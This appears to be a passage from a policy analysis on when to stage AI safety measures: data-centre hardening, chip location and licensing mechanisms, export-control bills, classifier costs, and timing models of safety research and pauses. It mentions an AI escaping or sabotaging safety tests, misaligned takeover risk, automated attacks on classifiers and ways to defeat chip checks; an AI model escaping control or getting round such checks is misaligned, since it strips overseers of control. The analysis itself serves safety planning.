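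They would also do little to protect the methods behind a model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a few lines of code or a short conversation can give away a valuable technique. Defending these techniques against the most capable states could require isolated workplaces, limits on travel and remote work, and years of preparation. Against less capable attackers, however, they find that a company can make useful progress mostly with ordinary security practices.

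### Comparing the three plans

| | Published cost | Lost productivity | Lead time | Protection in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hardening list | no estimate known | probably small | most items by July 2027 | increases with each item, but may not stop a leading state |
| SL5 readiness | no estimate known for a single developer | small before activation, large afterwards | ready by 2028 or 2029, then up to six months | little from the slow parts alone |
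| RAND's inference centres | no estimate known | large inside the centres, none elsewhere | no date, but the technology exists | strong for models kept only there, none for the rest |

The best-known public figure for the cost of SL5 is still Nevo's, which is tens of billions of dollars for full-size government data centres. A company can't use it to work out what preparing one site would cost, or how much of that would go on shielding rather than on computers it would buy anyway. Without these figures for a single site, nobody can calculate the staging premium for any of the plans.

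Lost productivity could matter more than construction costs. The draft standard forbids researchers to write and run code interactively where they have direct access to the weights. Thiergart considers the strict separation of information in secret government programmes too costly for AI companies, and doubts that leading engineers would move to remote data centres. The draft would let them work from secure offices in cities such as San Francisco, over encrypted links. This arrangement would save the most productivity, but it is also one of the least certain, because the draft says it is unclear whether anyone can protect long-distance links against a state. Anthropic's roadmap doesn't say how much productivity its prototype loses. Publishing that figure would help other developers decide whether to prepare for isolation at all.

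The hardening list is the only one of the three plans with a completion date in 2027. RAND says that builders can use proven technologies today, but it recommends detailed design and prototyping first, so a working centre probably won't be ready soon. If a state makes its main attempt to steal the weights in 2027, a developer will have to rely mostly on what it has hardened by then. If the attempt comes in 2029 or later, the measures that take longer to build will matter more, and a developer that had spent everything on hardening would regret it.

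A developer can act before settling this question, because some of the preparation costs little if it is done at the right time. Companies are designing new data centres now, and they can choose layouts that leave room for shielding and separate enclaves. If Harris is right about stranded assets, they can do this at each site only before construction begins.

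## Mechanisms in AI chips and the growing stock of chips without them

Adding safety mechanisms to AI chips has a deadline much like the one for shielding a data centre. A chip made without a mechanism may stay in use for years. Until makers include the mechanism, each year's sales add to the stock of chips in use without it.

### What the mechanisms are for

Developers train and run AI models on specialised chips called accelerators, such as Nvidia's data centre GPUs. A chip mechanism is hardware or software, in or beside an accelerator, that lets an outsider check where the chip is, what its owner uses it for, or whether the owner is following a rule. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds. A location check would let owners show that their chips have not gone to a banned country. Other mechanisms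 would report how much computing power went into training a model, or which accelerators were connected during training. Offline licensing would enforce a rule directly by letting a chip run only while it held a valid licence.

Governments are interested in chips because anyone can copy data and algorithms, while advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Existing rules on computing power rely largely on trust. The EU AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, regulators depend on figures that developers report themselves. A treaty would need better evidence, since states that suspect each other of cheating have a reason to cheat too.

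The United States has a more immediate use for location checks. It restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers ship them there through other countries. The *Financial Times* found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had secretly reached China in three months, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

How well a mechanism must resist tampering depends on its purpose. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that a seal that shows signs of tampering is enough to verify past use, because a cheat who wants to stay hidden cannot break many seals. A promise about future use requires a chip that disables itself, because an owner who no longer cares about detection could otherwise break the seal openly and keep using the chip.

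### Four possible stages

Cloud providers could carry out a first stage without changing any chips. They already record which accelerators each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Programs that analyse such data have recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Providers could also verify their customers' identities, as banks do. These measures miss companies that run their own chips, and a customer whom one provider turns away can split the work among several others.

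Software can add a location check to chips already in use. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 300 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem nearer only by extracting its secret key and using the key elsewhere. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a US research group, puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

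Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, uses a program on the server to send readings to an Nvidia cloud service. It works with three generations of chips but gives cryptographic proof of identity only for the newer two, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

Firmware, the code that runs a device's basic functions, is harder to change than ordinary software because many devices accept only code that the manufacturer has signed. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a firmware update could make existing accelerators stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renewed their authorisation. But an attacker with physical access may be able to defeat the signature check by disturbing the device's voltage while the check runs.

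A retrofit adds a separate device to a finished accelerator. Petrie and Aarne's proposal, "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (flexHEG), combines a small processor that checks the rules with an enclosure that protects against tampering. The processor could sit in a spare slot in the server or replace the network card. Replacing the card would put it on the path of data entering and leaving the accelerator, and a company other than the chip maker might be able to do the work. But a smuggler could divert chips before anyone fits the device, and a separate device may be easier for an attacker to disconnect.

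Building the same functions into the chip makes them harder to bypass, because an attacker can't easily alter signals that never leave the chip. Ansari describes a design that would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with an allowance that falls as the chip computes. The blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's area. Nobody has a working prototype of this kind of metering. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined opponent.

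| Stage | Readiness | Lead time | Cost | Resistance to tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud records and customer checks | records usable now, identity checks nearly ready | short | low, since providers already hold much of the data | low against customers who split or disguise their work |
| Software or firmware checks | software in use, firmware needs the manufacturer's help | short for software | Nvidia's software is free, other costs unknown | low for software, higher for firmware |
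| Retrofitted devices | design stage | shorter than for new chips, with 2027 as a goal | no estimate known | depends on the enclosure |
| Features in new chips | needs research | 1 to 4 years, then about 3 to 4 years to spread | small in chip area, development cost unknown | potentially the highest |

Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers might accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent to satisfy a regulation, and 20 percent with strong support from top leaders. For a $10 billion data centre, these limits would be $100–200 million, $500 million and $2 billion. Designers do not yet know whether they can meet these targets.

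### How quickly new chips replace old ones

Suppose that total computing power doubles every year and that every new chip carries a mechanism from today on. After one year, half of the stock has the mechanism, and after three years 87.5 percent has it, even if nobody retires an old chip. If the doubling time is D years, the covered share after t years is

1 - 2^(-t/D).

The one-year doubling time is an assumption. Ansari gives a published estimate of about six months for the computing power that developers use to train leading models. The world's stock of chips may grow more slowly than that, because developers can also enlarge a training run by using the same chips for longer or taking chips from other work, so six months serves here as a fast case.

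| | Stock doubles every 12 months | Stock doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Covered after 1 year | 50 percent | 75 percent |
| Covered after 2 years | 75 percent | 94 percent |
| Covered after 3 years | 87.5 percent | 98 percent |
| Effect of one year's delay on the uncovered amount | doubles it | quadruples it |

Fast growth therefore helps a builder who has already started, but it also makes delay more harmful, because a late start leaves far more computing power permanently uncovered. The covered share three years after the start is the same whenever the builder starts.

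Whether the share or the amount of uncovered chips matters more depends on the danger. For the most advanced models, the share matters more, since old chips soon provide too little of the total computing power to train a competitive model. For a dangerous model that needs a fixed amount of computing power, the share can be misleading. Suppose that training such a model takes 5 percent of today's stock. The chips now in use are then enough for 20 such projects at once, no matter how many covered chips are added later. If the mechanisms were delayed by three years and the stock doubled each year, the uncovered chips would be enough for 160. Better algorithms would raise both numbers.

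The delay would be long even if work began now. Ansari, citing earlier work by Aarne and colleagues, gives 18 months to 4 years for leading chip firms to develop on-chip metering and about 4 more years for it to spread widely enough. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading designs would take 1 to 4 years. Using data from the research institute Epoch AI, they add 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful in frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. The two estimates are fairly close, but this is weak confirmation because Aarne contributed to both.

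If chip makers began in January 2027, Petrie and Aarne's range would end between autumn 2030 and late 2034. Before the first new chip shipped, the stock of chips without the mechanism would grow to between 2 and 16 times its present size if it doubled every year, or between 4 and 256 times if it doubled every six months. Whether the design period is short or long therefore matters more than a small improvement in the design.

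Retrofits can shrink this backlog. In a hypothetical case, total computing power doubles every year, a retrofit is ready after one year, and a built-in mechanism is ready after three. If a government waits for the built-in mechanism, eight times today's computing power will lack one by then. If manufacturers instead fit the retrofit to all new accelerators once it is ready, only twice today's computing power will be left without a mechanism. Retrofitting those older chips as well would cover as much computing power as the next year's production adds. It would probably cost more than fitting the new chips, because older chips are less powerful and so there are more of them to fit. Each further year of delay doubles the computing power that has to be retrofitted.

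A legal rule can apply to existing chips without any retrofit. Under a Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November 2026, a data centre operator abroad may need a licence before using certain chips already on site to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The difficulty is finding out whether operators comply.

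### The US proposals on chip location

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a version that did not compel companies to track locations or install a remote off-switch (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026). That version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as a periodic audit. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that companies could remove incriminating items before an audit they expect, and says inspections should be random or at very short notice.

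CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million over 2026–2031, enough for about ten more employees at the office that enforces export controls. CBO did not estimate what exporters would spend on the mechanisms themselves, which could be more.

By early December the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed sources who said that the last senator whose approval the bill needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chip exports. Both houses still had to pass the defence bill, as they have done every year for half a century.

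The chip industry has raised technical and commercial objections. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

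Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. On 30 November the company said it would require "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool already monitored more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). This shows that Nvidia can run such software on a large scale, although O'Gara and colleagues give the same number of chips as typical of a single leading developer. The deployment is not evidence that the software can catch a smuggler who tries to deceive it. Nvidia has given no start date and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, has disclosed no penalty for customers who refuse.

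The commercial objection is harder to dismiss. Industry executives expect compulsory tracking to discourage exports, and trade groups think Chinese competitors would gain, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. But a check could help sales if it made export approval easier. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a US company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that it would gladly adopt Nvidia's tool if that helped its customers get approval to buy chips.

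### Starting with a weak mechanism

An early location check would give officials experience with false alarms, missing replies and uncooperative owners before they had to rely on a stronger system. It would also establish a legal duty for exporters to secure their chips, which the government could tighten later. The bill would require the Commerce Department to report to Congress on how well the mechanisms work, which could guide the next stage.

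Foster's present bill would reveal where chips are, but would not let anyone disable smuggled ones. Next year he intends to propose a second stage, in which advanced chips would check for a valid licence before they connect, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). If Congress passes both bills, the United States will have adopted the weaker measure first and the stronger one later.

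A weak check also carries risks. Smugglers can practise evading it, and an owner who controls the server also controls the program that reports on it. Even a perfect location check would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips that stay in Malaysia. Officials who see every chip in its proper place may wrongly conclude that they have solved the problem.

Foreign buyers may also distrust a mechanism that sends data to an American company, and a rival state would be unlikely to accept one in a treaty. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG to be open to inspection, so that each side can confirm it contains no hidden means of surveillance or control. Experience with Nvidia's software might therefore help export control but do little to advance a treaty. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature.

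An early law could also lock in a poor standard. The committee's version requires reliable verification only as far as practicable, using techniques "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". If officials read this literally, exporters could keep using 2026 methods after better ones appear. Congress could avoid this by requiring regular reviews of the standard.

A weak first stage would do the most harm by delaying the strong one. In the hypothetical example, a built-in mechanism is three years away and the stock of computing power doubles every year. If work on the location check, or satisfaction with it, delays the built-in mechanism by a year, the computing power that never gets the mechanism rises from 8 to 16 times today's stock. An early check is therefore easiest to justify when it uses existing software and leaves chip designers free to work on the next stage.

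FlexHEG could be introduced in stages, as each part becomes ready. Manufacturers could install the processor and enclosure before anyone agreed on the rules, and later load whatever rules enough of the designated parties approved. Installing the hardware early would keep the most important options open, because hardware, unlike rules, takes years to replace. But owners would have to accept a device without knowing how it would later be used, and the right to approve updates could become the hardest part of a treaty to negotiate.

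### Leverage that may fade

Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands supplies much of the equipment. While production remains this concentrated, the United States and its allies can put a mechanism into most new chips by persuading or compelling a few firms. Ansari warns that this opportunity is shrinking and may last about as long as the mechanisms take to develop, which is an argument for starting early.

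Opponents reply that a mandate could drive buyers away. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), whose author voted for tighter satellite export rules as a congressman in 1998, says foreign manufacturers responded to those rules by selling satellites without American parts. It also points to Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

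Neither example closely resembles a location check. The satellite rules put a whole product under the same controls as missiles, a far heavier burden than free software. Huawei's growth came in a market where export controls already limited American sales, so it is weak evidence about whether buyers in Malaysia or Brazil would give up Nvidia chips to avoid tracking. Both examples are stronger evidence against mechanisms that are expensive or can switch off a customer's chips.

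Starting early would not preserve the leverage. Suppose that the stock doubles yearly and that firms using the mechanism supply 90 percent of new computing power for three years. The mechanism then covers 79 percent of the stock. If those firms' share of new supply falls to 50 percent for the next two years, coverage drops to 57 percent, because recent chips make up most of the stock. A government that wants lasting coverage would have to use its leverage, while it lasts, to bring other chip-making countries into an agreement.

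## Better safety technology later against exposure now

A government that requires a safety mechanism in every new chip commits itself to the designs available at the time. If safety technology is improving quickly, waiting a year may bring a cheaper or stronger mechanism, but the danger continues during that year. Builders of classifiers and secure data centres face the same choice, as do developers deciding when to do their safety research.

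### How fast one safeguard improved

Anthropic has published figures for two generations of its classifiers. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first generation added 23.7 percent to the computing power needed to run the model and raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor that used 40 times less computing power than an intermediate design. The intermediate design had used about 50 percent more than the first generation, so the successor used about 27 times less than the first generation. If the first generation's overhead was still near 23.7 percent, the successor's is below 1 percent.

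Part of the saving came from general progress in AI, as newer underlying models and more efficient software cut the cost of running the main classifier to a third. The researchers also began checking all traffic with a cheap classifier first and passing only the suspicious part, about a tenth, to the expensive one. In the final version, the first check costs almost nothing to run because it reuses calculations Claude already does while writing an answer.

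The improvement in refusals is less certain. The new system flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic, compared with the earlier 0.38 percent, but the two figures come from different tests. According to a table from the 2026 paper, reproduced by the vendor blog OwnYourAI, the first-generation design flagged 0.073 percent of production traffic. On that comparison, refusals fell by about a third.

Testing has also become faster. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could match the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which rewards successful attacks, at finding weaknesses in its classifiers. In October it reported that it had succeeded almost three months early. In 24 comparisons, covering eight questions on each of three generations of classifiers, its automated system beat the best human submission 23 times and matched it once. The system took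 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which makes the classifiers. Reviewers accepted *Constitutional Classifiers++* for ICLR, a machine learning conference, but they probably could not check measurements of private traffic. Anthropic has not yet published a detailed account of the automated testing. The test result shows that the company can find weaknesses sooner, and so can start on the next version sooner, but it does not measure how much harder each generation was to break. Attackers may also speed up by automating their own searches.

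Manne's rule favours smaller, more frequent stages when costs are falling, but falling costs are a weak reason to postpone a classifier. Most of a classifier's cost is computing power, so the developer stops paying for the old version when it switches to a better one. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on running its models, the first-generation classifiers would cost $237 million a year and their successors about $9 million. If it started a year before the successors were ready, it would pay $237 million for a year of protection that it would otherwise lack. The owner of a shielded building, by contrast, has already paid most of the cost when a better design appears.

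### Waiting, piloting and committing

A builder who expects better technology can also run a pilot, which costs less than the full measure and teaches the builder how to use whatever comes next. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares this with waiting and with committing at once. The paper is about companies adopting AI products, but the problem has a similar structure. Tewari works at an investment firm that may profit from such adoption.

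In Tewari's model, a firm that commits now pays the full cost, benefits immediately and gets only part of later improvements in the technology. A firm that waits pays nothing and decides in the next period, when it can see how much the technology has improved. A firm that runs a pilot pays a small sum, gets no immediate benefit, and will use the technology better if it later buys it. This pilot protects nothing while it runs, so unlike Nevo's pilot sites, it isn't a stage.

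The share of later improvements that an early system can capture often determines whether it is better to commit now, wait or pilot. In one of Tewari's invented examples, the full system costs 2 and the technology should improve by 80 percent. If the early system captures a fifth of that improvement, committing now is worth -0.098, waiting 0.014 and piloting 0.117. If it captures four-fifths, committing is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. A classifier that the developer can replace without changing anything else is close to the four-fifths case. Security features etched into a chip are closer to the one-fifth case, because the owner can't add newer circuits to them.

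Faster expected progress in safety technology can make firms commit later, even though it makes the technology more valuable. It can also make a pilot more attractive, provided that the lessons still apply to the next generation. A pilot is better than waiting only if the expected value of those lessons exceeds the pilot's cost. Anthropic's isolation prototype is probably worth its cost, because the company can use its inventory of controls and its findings about lost productivity whichever equipment it buys later.

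Pilots can also save money by showing that a measure adds nothing. Anthropic tried separately reviewing a sample of its training data against the document that sets out how Claude should behave. This found nothing that existing checks had missed, so the company stopped running the review routinely.

The immediate benefit of committing to a safety measure is the harm it prevents in the meantime. Tewari sets this benefit at 0.8 in the example where piloting is the best choice. If it were about 27 percent larger and nothing else changed, committing at once would be best despite the outdated design. The case for "pilot early, commit late" is therefore strongest when the danger is small now and large later.

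### A model of safety research under a deadline

Developers can carry the results of safety research over to later models. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) asks how much safety research a developer must do, and when, if a regulator limits both the danger and the delay. The numbers in this November 2026 preprint come mainly from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and from Gan's own illustrative assumptions, and none are measured.

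The model covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the AI Futures Project's example, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. Gan assumes that a developer's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the developer uses 45 percent of it to serve customers, 50 percent for research that makes models more capable, and 5 percent for safety research.

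Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that lowers the hazard of every later model:

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(-S).

Here h is the monthly hazard of running the current model, k is the hazard of each unit of progress to a stronger one, and speed is the rate of that progress. Both h and k rise as models become more capable. Slowing down adds months of running each model and doesn't reduce the hazard of progress, which depends on how far capability advances. The extra time helps only if the developer learns enough from it. If safety research had no effect, cutting capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

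The regulator promises to keep the hazard below 0.0492 a month for three leading companies together, or about 1.6 percent a month for each, and not to delay any level of capability by more than 12 months relative to full-speed development. The time limit represents the threat of a foreign rival, which the AI Futures Project thinks would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers halted.

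To keep both promises, the developer must bring the final model's hazard down to the ceiling within the time the regulator allows. Without any safety knowledge, running that model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so the developer must halve the hazard about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all the developer's computing power goes into safety research, so the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. The regulator allows at most 30 months, which is the 18 months of the full-speed path plus 12 months of delay.

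The figure of 2.9 months is a guess, though it seems to leave plenty of time. The AI Futures Project judged that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats this regime as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual 5 percent share. For the chance to fall to 40 percent, each month of research at that share has to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan then assumes diminishing returns, so that 20 times as much computing power makes research only 2.74 times as fast.

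If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan estimates, 30 months is too short and no plan can keep both promises. A regulator who can't rule out that it is only half as productive as estimated therefore can't guarantee them. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms. The classifier results don't settle the question either, because a fall in a safeguard's running cost is weak evidence of how much the safeguard lowers the chance of catastrophe.

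### Learning first, then repeating the path

The calculation gives only a minimum, because it leaves no computing power for developing the final model. Gan proposes doing safety research and model development mostly in sequence. For the first 12 months, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research and does not advance its models. It then follows the original 18-month path, a year late.

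The second part takes only a small share of the developer's computing power after the year of waiting. Computing power quadruples during that year, so research that would have taken half of it at the start now takes an eighth. The developer can follow the same path at the same speed and put the other seven-eighths into safety research, which makes learning almost as fast as it was during the pause.

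This plan just meets the ceiling at 0.69 times the estimated productivity. It needs more than the minimum of 0.57 mainly because advancing to the final model at full speed is as hazardous as running it, so the developer must halve the hazard once more. Although the plan puts learning first, only about 41 percent of the total reduction, measured in halvings, comes from the year of waiting. The other 59 percent comes from research done after development resumes.

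At that lowest workable productivity, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent for full speed in the original scenario. Customers would lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise receive over five years, and they would receive nothing for the first 30 months. The five-year loss looks small only because Gan expects most of the value to come after that period, when models are much better and computing power is far more abundant. If the full-speed period lasted 36 months instead of 18, the loss would be 43 percent.

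Gan also examines cheaper versions, which work only if the regulator can rule out low productivity. In the next table, productivity is relative to Gan's estimate, and the last two columns assume that the estimate is correct.

| Plan | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Five-year services lost | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | breaks the ceiling | none | 75 percent |
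| 12 months of learning, then all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 13 percent | 2 percent |
| 7.5 months of learning, then 40 percent to safety | 1.00 | 4.1 percent | 8 percent |
| 12 months of learning, then the usual 5 percent to safety | 1.08 | 4.7 percent | 9 percent |

The third plan shows the value of better evidence. A regulator who knew the estimate was correct could require less than eight months of learning, and would cost customers less than a third as much as a regulator who had to prepare for a productivity of 0.69. But the cheaper plan leaves four times the risk, because the developer does only as much safety research as the ceiling requires. The ceiling is also loose, since a hazard that stayed at the limit for all 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe.

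Growth in computing power makes the plan easier to carry out, but the plan doesn't depend on it entirely. In a simpler version of the model, where only running an AI model is dangerous, the plan needs productivity to be 3.3 percent above the theoretical minimum if computing power doubles every six months, and 17 percent above it if computing power doesn't grow.

A more important assumption is that safety research on today's models will still protect much stronger ones. If half of this knowledge becomes useless by the end of the period, the plan works only if safety research is more productive than Gan estimates. Tewari's model has a similar weakness, because the value it assigns to acting early depends on how well early work fits later technology.

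The forecast of a 75 percent risk is also far above many others. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gives catastrophic outcomes a 5 to 10 percent chance. A lower forecast doesn't change the productivity that the plans require, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the ceiling stayed the same, the developer would need less safety research.

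### When a later pause would be better

Safety researchers may achieve more once they can study stronger models and use them as assistants, which is an argument for pausing later. Under Gan's timing condition, a later pause is better only if the extra protection it gives once it starts exceeds the protection lost by waiting plus any increase in the danger of standing still. That danger grows because the developer would be running a stronger model during the pause.

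For a short pause, the benefit per month is roughly

m × A - w,

where m is the share of later hazard that a month of research removes, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of running the current model while progress stops. At the start of the 18 months, research at the usual 5 percent share gives m = 0.086, A = 1.386 and w = 0.002, so each month of pause removes about 0.117 from the total hazard. The benefit then shrinks, because there is less hazard left to prevent and the current model has become more dangerous. After month 15.9 a pause does more harm than good.

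Gan tests how this changes if research becomes more productive or knowledge fades. The table gives the results for a single 12-month pause in which the developer moves its capability research budget to safety. Without a pause, the risk is 75 percent in every row.

| Productivity of safety research at the end of the period | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start the pause | Fall in risk if it starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
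|---|---|---|---|---|
| same as at the start | all | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| 3 times higher | all | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| same as at the start | half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| 3 times higher | half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

A threefold rise in productivity does not by itself justify waiting. Pausing later is clearly better only when much of the early knowledge also fades, and even then the gain is about 3 points. In this scenario, a developer who is unsure when to start loses little by starting early.

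A ceiling on the monthly hazard limits the choice further, since later research can't undo a danger that people have already faced. In the last row of the table, if the ceiling is 0.15 a month, about three times Gan's main figure, the developer can keep both promises only by starting the pause between months 13.5 and 15.8. If the pause starts earlier, too little of the knowledge survives to protect the final models, and if it starts later, the hazard has already exceeded the ceiling. At the main ceiling of 0.0492, no starting date works, because the developer in this example returns to spending only 5 percent on safety after the pause.

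Starting early is a bigger disadvantage for some safety measures than for research. Today's knowledge about how models go wrong may apply to next year's models at no extra cost, whereas a chip mechanism protects only the chips that contain it. On the other hand, Gan's condition counts only the lead in learning, not construction time. A measure that takes three years to build can't be put off until the best month in an 18-month period.

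### Who gives up the computing power

Under the learn-first plan, customers and capability research both give up computing power. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks which of them should give up the computing power for additional safety research. If it comes from customers, development continues on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, safety researchers have more time before each stronger model arrives, but the world spends longer with each existing model and customers wait longer for better ones.

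The best source of computing power for safety research depends on what happens to capability research's share once the final model exists. If the developer can give that share to customers straight away, they lose more from a late finish than from giving up computing power for safety research now. If it can't, they lose little from a delay, and capability research should contribute too. In the main scenario, customers are the better source only if their share reaches at least 63.5 percent after the period ends. They start with 45 percent, so they would need to gain at least 18.5 of the 50 percentage points that capability research had been using.

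The dividing line moves if capability research already takes most of the computing power, because a cut of a given size slows the research less when its budget is large. Gan finds that once capability research's share reaches about 64 percent, it becomes the better place to take computing power from at any level of later customer use. In one leading developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of spending on computing power is for uses other than serving paying customers. That category may include more than capability research, so the comparison is only suggestive.

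Gan also concludes that safety research that reduces services to customers should come early. Early knowledge protects against more of the remaining hazard, and customers lose less at the start, when models are weaker and computing power is scarcer. If the research takes up 11.5 percent of the services customers would receive during the 18 months, doing it early reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying development. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, it falls to 14 percent. Of the tested policies that also cut capability research, the best lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

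A 51 percent risk is still much higher than the 8 percent left by a year of learning. But if both papers value services in the same way, the year of learning costs customers at least 15 times as much as the smaller measure. The smaller measure also needs no extra time, so a developer could adopt it without falling behind a rival. It could serve as a first stage while the regulator gathers evidence on whether a longer pause is worthwhile.

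Committing to a fixed safety share before anyone knows how productive the research will be has little downside in most of Gan's tests. The exception is safety research that also makes models more capable, which changes the cost of a fixed share and therefore which shares the regulator can afford. Regulators may not notice this effect, because safety and capability research can look alike from outside.

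### Moving fast, then pausing before deployment

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, recommends nearly the opposite order. In many of the cases he calculates, developers should move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with human-level abilities in all areas, and then pause briefly before deploying it widely.

Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are alive now. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400 years by curing disease and ageing. Launching it immediately would raise their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeded 97 percent, because 3 percent of 1,400 years is about 40 years. Delaying the launch also means that more people die before it, since 170,000 people die every day.

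Under these assumptions, about one person in 40 loses the chance to benefit during each year of waiting. In the simplest version, if the chance of success is now 80 percent, waiting a year is worthwhile only if safety work raises that chance to about 82 percent or more. Worthwhile delays are therefore longest when safety research makes moderate or slow progress. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it achieves almost nothing, waiting is usually pointless.

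Bostrom favors a late pause because he expects safety research to speed up once researchers can examine the actual system. He assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and then diminishing returns. For a wide range of risks, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. In some cases, it is worth accelerating earlier development to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

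He also adds safety tests, so the best launch date depends on their results. In his example, the developer runs another test each time safety work has reduced the risk by a fifth, and a system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. A system with a 90 percent chance of causing catastrophe will fail repeatedly. One with a 10 percent chance passes nine times in ten, and one with a 20 percent chance passes eight times in ten, so a few tests can't distinguish them. The developer can launch sooner when the results are good and wait longer when they are bad, but the tests give little assurance that the remaining risk is small.

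Bostrom and Gan disagree mainly about when the danger begins. In Bostrom's basic model, any catastrophe happens at launch, so researchers can study a finished but undeployed system without risking it. In Gan's model, training a stronger system is dangerous, and so is each month of running it, including during the pause. Bostrom's late pause looks better if developers can safely contain an advanced system while they study it, but much of the safety work has to come first if the system could escape or sabotage the tests. An isolated facility could make a late pause safer, but only if the developer started building it years earlier.

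The restriction to people now alive also matters a great deal. At Bostrom's constant death rate, about seven in ten of them would die during a 50-year delay. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations would accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction, as Bostrom argued in 2003. He leaves a new analysis of that view to later work, so his figure of 97 percent is not a general limit on acceptable risk. The figure also depends on the very large gain in life expectancy. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

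### Rivals who deploy early

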